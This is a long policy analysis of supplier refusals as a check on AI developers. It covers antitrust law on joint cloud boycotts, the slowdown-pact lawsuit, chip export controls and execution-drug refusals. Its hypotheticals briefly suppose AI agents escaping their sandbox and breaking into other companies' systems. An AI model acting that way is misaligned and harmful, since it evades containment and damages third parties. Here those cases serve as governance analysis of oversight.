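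Since 2002 the Court of Justice has also allowed some professional and sporting rules that restrict competition to the extent necessary for a legitimate aim. In a 2023 judgment about football's governing bodies, it ruled that this justification is not available for agreements that restrict competition by object, which include most boycotts. The Commission's 2023 guidelines are more lenient towards technical standards, which they generally treat as lawful if anyone can take part in writing them, the procedure is transparent, compliance is voluntary, and everyone can use them on fair terms. Three cloud providers could probably write an audit standard that meets these conditions, but agreeing to enforce it would violate the condition that compliance is voluntary.

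### Three clouds and a failed audit

Suppose three cloud providers agree that every large AI developer must pass an annual audit under a standard they wrote, and that all three will suspend service to any developer that fails until it passes. Each provider also sells its own AI models. Together they have 65% of the cloud market, roughly the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google in 2023. One developer fails the audit because its agents can escape their sandbox. It loses all its computing and sues in the United States.

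The developer can easily prove the agreement, because the providers signed it. An unwritten understanding would also have been enough.

Market power is harder to prove. The providers would point to neoclouds as alternatives, and the developer would reply that it needs months to find enough chips there. The developer's 12-month loss would be good evidence that the three providers control something it needs. A more effective boycott makes market power easier to prove.

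The court would then look at purpose. The three providers could show that they worried about escaping agents, but each also stands to gain customers when a competing developer goes offline. A boycott by companies with market power that denies a competitor a necessary supply closely resembles the type that courts condemn outright under the per se rule. The providers' best hope of avoiding that rule is that courts have little experience of AI audits, because, as Felstead notes, courts sometimes decline to apply it to unfamiliar arrangements.

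Even under the rule of reason, the developer could point to less restrictive means. The providers could publish the audit result and let each company decide how to respond. They could also put risky tests in stronger sandboxes, or cap training without cutting off the developer's customers.

The providers' procedure would also count against them, because they wrote the standard, compete with the companies they apply it to, and offer no appeal. Under *Northwest Wholesale Stationers*, the lack of a hearing would not by itself make the boycott illegal, but it would make the providers' claim that they acted for safety harder to believe.

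The developer would probably win. A successful antitrust plaintiff in the United States receives three times its losses, so a developer that lost $1 billion would get $3 billion. It could collect the whole amount from any one of the three providers, and that provider could not make the others contribute.

Changing a single fact can alter the outcome:

| Change to the facts | Likely result in the United States | Likely result in the EU |
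|---|---|---|
| None | The developer probably wins | The developer probably wins |
| Each provider decides separately after an independent body publishes its finding | The providers probably win | The providers probably win under Article 101 |
| The standard is open to all and developers can appeal, but the providers still agree to refuse | Uncertain | The developer probably wins |
| A government lawfully orders the refusal | The providers win | The providers win if the order is binding under EU or national law |

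Deciding separately reduces suppliers' legal risk because Section 1 applies only to agreements. In *Twombly* (2007) the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs cannot base a case on parallel conduct alone. But courts will infer an agreement from parallel conduct if other evidence supports it, commonly evidence that each company did something that made sense only if its competitors did it too. Refusing a valuable customer fits that description, so suppliers' lack of incentive to refuse alone can become evidence of a conspiracy.

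A provider could defend itself by giving its own reasons for refusing, such as a breach of its contract or the risk of liability. It could also say that, once a competitor had refused, the goodwill it lost by serving the developer outweighed the revenue. A supplier may lawfully respond to its competitors' public actions. The providers' defence would be more convincing if they acted on different days and chose different sanctions.

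A court could also find that the independent body had organised a boycott if it privately asked each cloud provider to refuse and told each that the others had agreed. Felstead discusses a scheme in which AI developers would each contract with the same auditor and promise to pause if any of them failed its tests. Felstead thinks this could work like an agreement to limit output, although an independent auditor and objective tests might persuade a court to apply the rule of reason. For cloud providers, it would be safer for the auditor to publish its findings without asking anyone to promise a response. Members of the gene synthesis consortium already make such decisions separately.

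An open standard and a right of appeal help the providers' case because they make it less likely that the providers designed the test to exclude a competitor. The main defect is that the providers still agree to cut off a customer that some of them might have been willing to serve. EU law would still require them to show that doing so was indispensable.

Suppliers that refuse a customer together because a lawful order requires it are not liable under American antitrust law, because they did not make the decision. If an official only encouraged three cloud providers to drop a developer, that encouragement would not protect them from a lawsuit. In a 1940 case, oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and approved of their plan to support prices, and the Supreme Court said that this gave them no immunity. Even an American order would not necessarily excuse suppliers in Europe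 if their refusal harmed competition there.

### What the available shields cover

Companies that want to cooperate on safety can reduce their antitrust risk in several ways, but most of these protect an audit better than a refusal to supply.

The Justice Department will review a proposed arrangement and state in a business review letter whether it intends to sue, but the cloud providers would have to ask before they started. A favourable letter reflects only the department's present intentions and does not stop anyone else from suing, and private companies and individuals bring most American antitrust cases. Mondaq notes that courts may still find such guidance persuasive. The Justice Department and the FTC also offered more general reassurance in guidelines on cooperation between competitors until they withdrew them in December 2024. The cloud providers could hardly have relied on those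 guidelines anyway, because the protection for ordinary collaborations stopped at a combined market share of 20%.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge contracts for joint research, testing and production under the rule of reason. If the companies also notify the government, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual losses, which would reduce the $3 billion award to $1 billion. But the Act excludes most agreements that restrict how a participant markets or provides its products. Three cloud providers could rely on the Act to develop an audit together, but would probably lose its protection if they agreed to refuse service.

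The Act also protects organisations that develop voluntary standards, but not the companies that take part in them. Felstead suggests amending the Act to allow temporary safety pauses under a transparent and reviewable process. Congress could write a similar exception for suppliers, although Felstead's pause would apply to the companies making the agreement, whereas cloud providers would impose theirs on others.

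The Defense Production Act goes much further, allowing the government to sponsor a voluntary agreement among companies if the president finds conditions that may directly threaten the national defence. The Act defines national defence broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure. Before the agreement can take effect, the Attorney General must also find that no agreement less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve the purpose. Companies that follow the agreement have a defence against antitrust claims, including private ones. For actions in an emergency, they also have a defence against breach-of-contract claims, which a developer that lost its computing access would probably bring as well. FEMA, the federal emergency agency, used this power in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the COVID-19 pandemic.

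Of these shields, only this one could plausibly cover the refusal itself without a new law. But the government would control the meetings and the terms, so the cloud companies would be carrying out public policy more than exercising their own judgement. A defence agency might also have little interest in a developer that was merely careless, and officials could use the power against a company they disliked.

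Companies can also jointly ask the government to act, even if the result would hurt their competitors. The Supreme Court established this in *Noerr* (1961), a case about railways that had campaigned for laws against truckers. The three cloud companies could lobby together for a statute requiring them to refuse developers that fail an audit, but they could not start the boycott early to pressure Congress. In 1990 the Court ruled that lawyers in Washington, D.C., had acted illegally by jointly refusing court appointments until the city raised their pay, even though they were seeking legislation.

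### The dispute over a waiver

The law on safety agreements became a public issue on September 12, 2026, when Amodei called for AI developers to slow down. He proposed embedded evaluators and coordination among companies in democratic countries on safety standards and limits to development. He wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

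Without naming Anthropic, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, because they are asking for barriers against new competitors. The Indian Express reports that he was giving his personal opinion. Aidan Gomez, who co-founded the smaller Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few companies with shared commercial interests should not write the rules behind an antitrust waiver. Cohere competes with those companies, which may bias him but also means that a self-serving rule could hurt his company.

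The Justice Department was more open to discussion. Stanley Woodward, who heads its antitrust division, said that anyone from a leading AI laboratory with a concern would get a meeting, and the department was reportedly considering new guidance. Mondaq also quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, who said that genuine cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. Most of the experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted agreed that Congress should not create an exemption, and several wanted guidance instead. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, went further and called the request for an exemption "a ruse".

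The two sides were partly talking about different activities. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that companies could normally exchange technical information about cyber threats, and the same reasoning would cover warnings about a dangerous flaw in a model. It does not obviously cover an agreement about how fast to develop models. Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat such an agreement as a restriction on output, which is normally illegal per se. The law firm contrasts this with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. Kanter's reassurance fits joint research much better than a joint slowdown, so Amodei had reason to think that some of his proposal needed government help.

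OpenAI thought it could begin without a waiver. Chris Lehane, its chief lobbyist, said the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks.

### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On September 18, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the companies violated Section 1 by agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. They want triple damages and an injunction, and hope to represent other subscribers nationwide. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that the plaintiffs date the alleged coordination to July 2026, when leading laboratories signed a statement about the competitive pressure against slowing down alone.

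Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports, not leaked documents. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his competitors' replies as acceptance. They use his request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and OpenAI's refusal to wait for one as proof of intent. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, and they would not need to if *Professional Engineers* applies.

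The plaintiffs have to show that the companies agreed to slow down, and this is probably the weakest part of their case. An executive can publicly support a slower pace without promising a competitor to delay anything. The plaintiffs also have to show that slower improvement made their subscriptions worth less than they paid. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they accept that the companies may ask the government for regulation, which is consistent with *Noerr*.

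The early rulings have been about procedure. SpaceXAI tried to separate its part of the case and send it to arbitration, and the plaintiffs opposed this in late October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported on November 16, in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, that the judge had refused to separate the company from the case. That decision does not indicate whether the alleged agreement existed or was illegal.

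### What carries over to suppliers

*Buist* concerns developers that allegedly agreed to restrain themselves, whereas a supplier boycott would restrain somebody else, but the same rules on evidence apply to both. If three cloud providers publicly proposed, accepted and confirmed a plan to refuse reckless developers, a plaintiff would have stronger evidence than the *Buist* plaintiffs have. Cloud providers could exchange technical warnings about a customer's escaped agents as safely as developers can, provided they did not discuss prices, capacity plans or whom to serve.

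A supplier's motive may be harder to attack than a developer's. Developers that slow down together can save money on research without losing customers to one another. A cloud provider with no AI models and no shares in a developer only loses a sale when it refuses, and it removes no competitor. A boycott by several such providers would fit the description in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* less well, so a court would be more likely to weigh its effects. Amazon, Microsoft and Google cannot easily make this argument, because they compete with developers, own shares in them, or both.

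A developer that has lost its computing would be a more dangerous plaintiff for suppliers than its users, because it can show exactly when the harm began and how much business it lost. Its users might find it harder to sue. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that a federal judge in California dismissed the antitrust claim that ChatGPT users had brought over Microsoft's exclusive cloud deal with OpenAI. That case involved one supplier and no boycott, so it is only weak evidence of how a court would treat a joint refusal.

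An agreement among developers could also expose their suppliers to liability. Holland & Knight notes that the coordination Amodei suggests could include limits on the compute that companies use for training. Cloud providers could use their billing records to enforce such a limit. But if the developers' agreement to set the limit were illegal, a cloud provider that knowingly promised to enforce it could become a party to that agreement, even if it never communicated with another provider. Google would be exposed both as a developer that observed the limit and as a cloud provider that enforced it.

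## Whether refusal changes conduct or moves it elsewhere

Premise 6 is that a developer refused by a supplier will change its conduct rather than just switch suppliers. A lawful refusal can achieve nothing if the developer carries on as before with another supplier's computing.

In 2021, Parler changed suppliers after one refusal and changed its conduct after another. AWS stopped hosting it in January, and it was back online with a smaller host about five weeks later. Apple, which had also removed Parler from its app store, was harder to replace because the store was the only practical way onto an iPhone. Parler agreed to moderate posts more strictly, and Apple readmitted it that spring. Even then, Parler hid some posts on iPhones but left them visible on its website.

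### Four responses

A developer can respond to a refusal in four ways.

| Response | What makes it likely | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Comply with the supplier's demand | The demand is cheap and specific, and the supplier will resume service | Parler and Apple |
| Switch to another supplier | Others sell something similar and have capacity to spare | Parler and AWS |
| Evade the refusal by getting the same product indirectly | The product is easy to resell and hard to trace | Police in Xinjiang and Thermo Fisher |
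| Build its own supply | It needs a great deal for many years, and has money or a government behind it | China and AI chips |

A developer will usually comply if complying costs less than the cheapest way around the refusal. The hypothetical developer with 1,400 megawatts would lose 5.4 months' work if its largest supplier refused and replacement was slow, or 2.7 months' work if replacement was fast. If a month of its full computing is worth $200 million, the refusal would cost it $1,080 million in the slow case and $540 million in the fast one.

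If the supplier wants a safety test that costs $50 million, the developer should run it whether replacing the supplier would be fast or slow. If the supplier wants the developer to halt research and training, which use 70% of its computing, each month of the halt costs $140 million. The developer would rather lose the supplier than halt for more than about eight months, or four if replacement is fast. No supplier in this example therefore has enough leverage to make the developer stop research and training permanently.

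Limited evidence suggests that customers will comply with demands that are easy to meet. Customers of DNA providers routinely explain flagged orders, and Anthropic trained a new classifier within three weeks of the government's order against Fable 5. In both cases, the customer could expect to get back what it had lost. But easy steps can also be the easiest to fake, so a supplier that asks for one needs some way to check that the developer took it.

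### What chip controls did to Chinese developers

US controls on AI chips are the largest natural experiment in refusing to supply AI developers. But the controls depend on a company's nationality, not its conduct, so a developer cannot get chips by operating more safely. The experiment therefore shows how developers get around a refusal, but provides very little evidence about whether a refusal could make them safer.

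Buying what the rules allow is the response closest to compliance. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese companies bought more than a million of Nvidia's gaming and workstation cards in 2026. It also reports that they ordered more than 6 million of a new permitted card, at least twice as many as Nvidia could make in 2027. The banned B300 has about 5.7 times the new card's memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can fetch data.

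Many developers switched suppliers by renting chips abroad. Tencent arranged to lease 100,000 chips from Oracle in Southeast Asia. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, discussed renting at least 8,000 in Europe after the White House said the company had used a data centre in Thailand. One source said a supplier had proposed that Moonshot pay 30% to 50% more upfront than a non-Chinese customer.

Others allegedly evaded the controls. In March 2026, the Department of Justice announced charges against a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two other men (*Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*). Prosecutors say that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 as part of a scheme to send them to China. They specifically say that at least $510 million worth reached China, over a few weeks in spring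 2025.

One of the three, a contractor named Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). The co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, has pleaded not guilty, and the third man has not appeared in court. Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

China is also building its own supply, though its chipmakers still produce far less than its developers want.

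### What the black-market price shows

The price of a smuggled server is a rough measure of how much harder the controls make it to get one. In October 2026 a B300 rack reportedly sold for $2.8 million in China and about $600,000 internationally (Tom's Hardware), so the Chinese price was about 4.7 times as high. At those prices, the "rack" is presumably a standard eight-chip server. The two earlier pairs of prices in the table come from The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*, and the latest pair comes from Ferreira (2026), *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*.

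| Date | Price in China | Price in the US or internationally | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | About $570,000 | About $500,000 | 1.1 |
| April 2026 | About $1 million | About $550,000 | 1.8 |
| October 2026 | $2.8 million | About $600,000 | 4.7 |
| Late November 2026 | Up to $3.4 million | Not stated | 5 to 6 |

These figures come from traders and unnamed sources, and they don't all agree. For example, *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million* puts the US price at only about $400,000. But the servers clearly sell for more where they are banned than in the US.

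At October's prices, a developer with $600 million could buy 1,000 servers abroad but only 214 in China. That is a severe handicap, and finding the servers also takes time, but the existence of a market price means some buyers in China can still get them. Those servers may not last as long, because Nvidia refuses to service diverted machines.

The ratio overstates what the controls cost Chinese developers on average, because most of their computing comes from cheaper sources, including rented and domestic chips. The controls also didn't cause the whole increase, since demand was growing everywhere and China's government restricts supply too. The United States licenses sales of an older chip, the H200, but China has withheld approval for large imports, and about 600,000 H200s are reportedly waiting in Hong Kong. The price of an H200 server in China has still roughly tripled in a year.

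The Standard's sources say that prices rose sharply after the Super Micro prosecution, which frightened grey-market traders. A private supplier that refuses a developer cannot prosecute those who resell its products to that developer, so it should expect more leakage than the government did, and a lower ratio.

The controls also made chips easier for other developers to get. Stan (2026) reports in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* that after the November rule on remote access, sellers offered thousands of B300s that had been intended for data centres serving Chinese companies, and rental prices dipped. If a supplier refused a reckless developer, some of the computing could likewise go to that developer's competitors. The refusal would reduce risk only if those competitors were more careful.

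### How far behind Chinese developers are

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. A lag of that length is consistent with higher costs and delay, but it does not prove that the controls caused the lag.

The main evidence that the restrictions had an effect is the shortage of chips in China. Tom's Hardware puts the supply of Chinese-designed chips at no more than 3.5 million in 2026, against demand of well over 5 million. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Chinese developers are also paying five times the American price for computing, which they would hardly do if they had all they wanted.

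Sceptics can point out that American developers were already ahead when the first controls began. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, only weeks later, which was too soon for the controls to have affected Chinese models. Chinese developers also had stocks of chips and could rent others abroad. Scarcity may have pushed them to use their chips more efficiently, which would have narrowed the gap. Chinese models accounted for 32% of the world's token use in March 2026, well up on a year earlier, according to a Morgan Stanley note quoted in The Standard. Token use, the amount of text that models process, measures popularity, and a cheap model can be popular without being the most capable.

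The controls probably lengthened a lag that had other causes, but nobody can say by how many months. Most of the price increase came in 2026, so any effect on the models Chinese developers train may not be visible until 2027.

### Drug makers and executions

A powerful government backed the refusal to supply Chinese developers, while private companies, apparently acting on moral grounds, refused to supply American states that wanted to execute prisoners.

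Hospira was the only American maker of sodium thiopental, an anaesthetic that states used in lethal injections. In January 2011 it gave up making the drug. It had planned to resume production in Italy, but the Italian authorities wanted proof that the drug would never be used in an execution, and Hospira decided it could not guarantee this, according to the Associated Press's *U.S. company discontinues key death penalty drug* (2011).

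A shortage in 2010 had already led several states to look for other suppliers or drugs. According to the Death Penalty Information Center, Arizona and California sought foreign suppliers, Nebraska obtained thiopental from India, and Oklahoma switched to another sedative, pentobarbital. Within months, almost every state with the death penalty was using pentobarbital or planned to. In July 2011 its Danish manufacturer, Lundbeck, restricted distribution to keep the drug from prisons. Lundbeck's chief executive said the company had never sold directly to prisons and so could not guarantee success, according to the Center's *Pharmaceutical Company Restricts Access to Drug Used in U.S. Executions*. Pfizer imposed similar restrictions on its own drugs in 2016.

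The companies' morals may have mattered less than their governments'. Gibson and Lain (2015), in *Death Penalty Drugs and the International Moral Marketplace*, argue that European governments failed for decades to end the American death penalty through international law, and had more success by stopping exports of execution drugs. Hospira's story fits that account well. Berger (2020), in *Courts, Culture, and the Lethal Injection Stalemate*, thinks this is only part of the explanation, and that drug companies, investors, doctors and regulators all obstructed executions for their own reasons, usually without coordinating. If Berger is right, suppliers can sometimes have the effect of a boycott without making an agreement that would break competition law.

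Executions fell from 46 in 2010 to 28 in 2015, 20 in 2016 and 11 in 2021, when the pandemic was also causing delays. They then rose to 25 in 2024 and 47 in 2025 (Death Penalty Information Center, *Facts About the Death Penalty*, 2026).

How many executions the refusals prevented depends on what would have happened without them. States carried out 373 executions from 2011 to 2024. At the 2010 rate, they would have carried out 644, or 271 more. But executions had already fallen by more than half since their peak of 98 in 1999. If that decline had continued at the same rate, the total would have been about 400, only about 27 more than the actual figure. The decline is slower if measured from 2001, and continuing it at that rate gives a total of about 480. The refusals may therefore have had a large effect or hardly any, and they may only have delayed some of the executions they appeared to prevent.

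States determined to continue executions found other ways. Some bought from compounding pharmacies, which mix drugs to order, and many passed laws to keep their suppliers' names secret. Davis Vanguard's *American Juries Continue to Reject Death Penalty as States Expand Secrecy* (2026) reports that Kentucky and Idaho recently reduced public scrutiny of how they set their execution procedures. In January 2024 Alabama executed a man with nitrogen gas, a method no state had used before. Boynton's *The Surprising Cause of Increasingly Horrific Executions* (2025) blames such methods on the drug shortage, and therefore on the death penalty opponents who helped cause it. In June 2026 a federal court permanently barred Alabama from using nitrogen on one prisoner, finding the method unconstitutionally cruel.

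Elsewhere the delay lasted. Berger cites a count of twelve states in which problems with lethal injection had put executions on hold. He suggests that where public support was only modest, officials had little reason to work hard to get the drugs, and that long delays led people to ask why they had a death penalty at all. Officials in Florida evidently wanted to continue, as the state carried out 19 of the 47 U.S. executions in 2025, according to WKNO's *Executions nearly doubled in the U.S. last year, and soared abroad* (2026).

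A supplier's refusal may be most likely to stop a customer who was already partly inclined to stop. An AI company whose staff are divided over a risky project might drop it when a cloud provider objects, but a company that considers the project essential will look for another provider.

### When a delay is worth having

If a refusal mostly buys time, its value depends on what somebody does with the time. For the hypothetical developer, a refusal by one supplier costs between 0.8 and 5.4 months' work, and a refusal by all three costs 12 months or more. If the developer would have released a dangerous model at the end of that work, the delay gives others a chance to finish a safeguard first, such as a fix for the model or a defence against it. If a safeguard has the same chance of arriving each month, then

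chance it arrives during the delay = 1 − (1 − monthly chance)^months of delay.

| Delay | Safeguard close (10% a month) | Safeguard distant (1% a month) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 months | 8% | 1% |
| 5.4 months | 43% | 5% |
| 12 months | 72% | 11% |

A refusal may give researchers time to finish a safeguard before the developer finds another supplier. It is worthwhile if the chance of this, multiplied by the harm the safeguard would prevent, exceeds the losses the refusal causes everybody. A five-month delay therefore helps a lot if researchers are close to a fix, but hardly at all if nobody knows how to begin. A supplier that refuses should be able to say what it expects to happen during the delay.

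Some delays are worthwhile even if no safeguard follows. If a developer's agents are breaking into other companies' systems every week, each week the developer goes without computing power prevents some break-ins. A delay can also last until the law changes. Eleven states have abolished the death penalty in the last 20 years. If a drug shortage postponed an execution in one of those states until abolition, the prisoner would probably never be executed.

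The calculation assumes that nobody else builds the same dangerous model first. If a competitor is two months behind, delaying the leader by five months postpones the model by only two, and the supplier may know less about the company that then builds it.

### The costs of refusing

A supplier's refusal often harms bystanders first. Hospitals also used sodium thiopental, and after Hospira stopped making it, the American Society of Anesthesiologists asked the US government to allow imports. Riley's *Navigating the new era of assisted suicide and execution drugs* says that the drug makers' restrictions also drove some patients who wanted a doctor's help to die to use unregulated and dangerous alternatives. If a cloud provider cut off a large AI developer, the bystanders would be the businesses and people who use its models. The best reply is that a supplier can usually restrict use more selectively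 than Hospira did. Lundbeck kept selling pentobarbital for medical use and restricted who could get it, and a cloud provider can cap a developer's research and training without limiting the computing that serves customers. A chip manufacturer such as TSMC could seldom be so selective.

Refusals can also send business to less careful suppliers. Reprieve, which campaigns against the death penalty, warned in *Exposing the myth of the "humane execution"* that the few drug makers without sales controls risked becoming the states' main suppliers of execution drugs. Similarly, a laboratory refused by a DNA provider might buy a benchtop synthesizer instead. Tan thinks strict rules on remote access could push foreign data centres towards Chinese chips and perhaps Chinese technical standards.

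If a careful supplier was restraining its customer, refusing to supply it ends that restraint. But a supplier that would never refuse has little leverage, and the customer may behave no better for staying. Refusal may also leave the customer with suppliers that charge more or offer a worse product, as Chinese developers have found. The argument for continuing to supply is good only when the supplier can point to something it has got the customer to do.

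A supplier that cuts off a customer may no longer be able to see what that customer does. A cloud provider's billing records would no longer show whether the developer was starting a large training run, and states that switched to secret drug suppliers made the drugs' quality harder to check. A supplier can reduce this loss by reporting what it knows to the authorities before it refuses, or by capping the customer's computing so that the records continue. Less is lost if the supplier could see only billing records.

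Retaliation can fall on companies that had no part in the refusal. When the United States extended its export controls in 2025 to companies that were majority-owned by restricted Chinese firms, China restricted exports of rare earths, although Tan notes that American tariffs were also a cause. China makes 93% of the world's magnets, which American weapons makers need. Both governments suspended their measures for a year. Developers don't control a material like rare earths, but the largest could retaliate by moving their other business away from a supplier or persuading their government to act against that supplier.

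Tan reports a related argument for waiting: the United States can cut off cloud access only once, so it should not waste the threat on a small gain. This argument applies to cut-offs, which give the customer a strong reason to become independent of the supplier. It applies much less to a supplier that asks for a specific safety step and resumes service when the developer takes it. That developer has less reason to retaliate or to spend billions of dollars replacing the supplier, so the supplier may be able to ask again.
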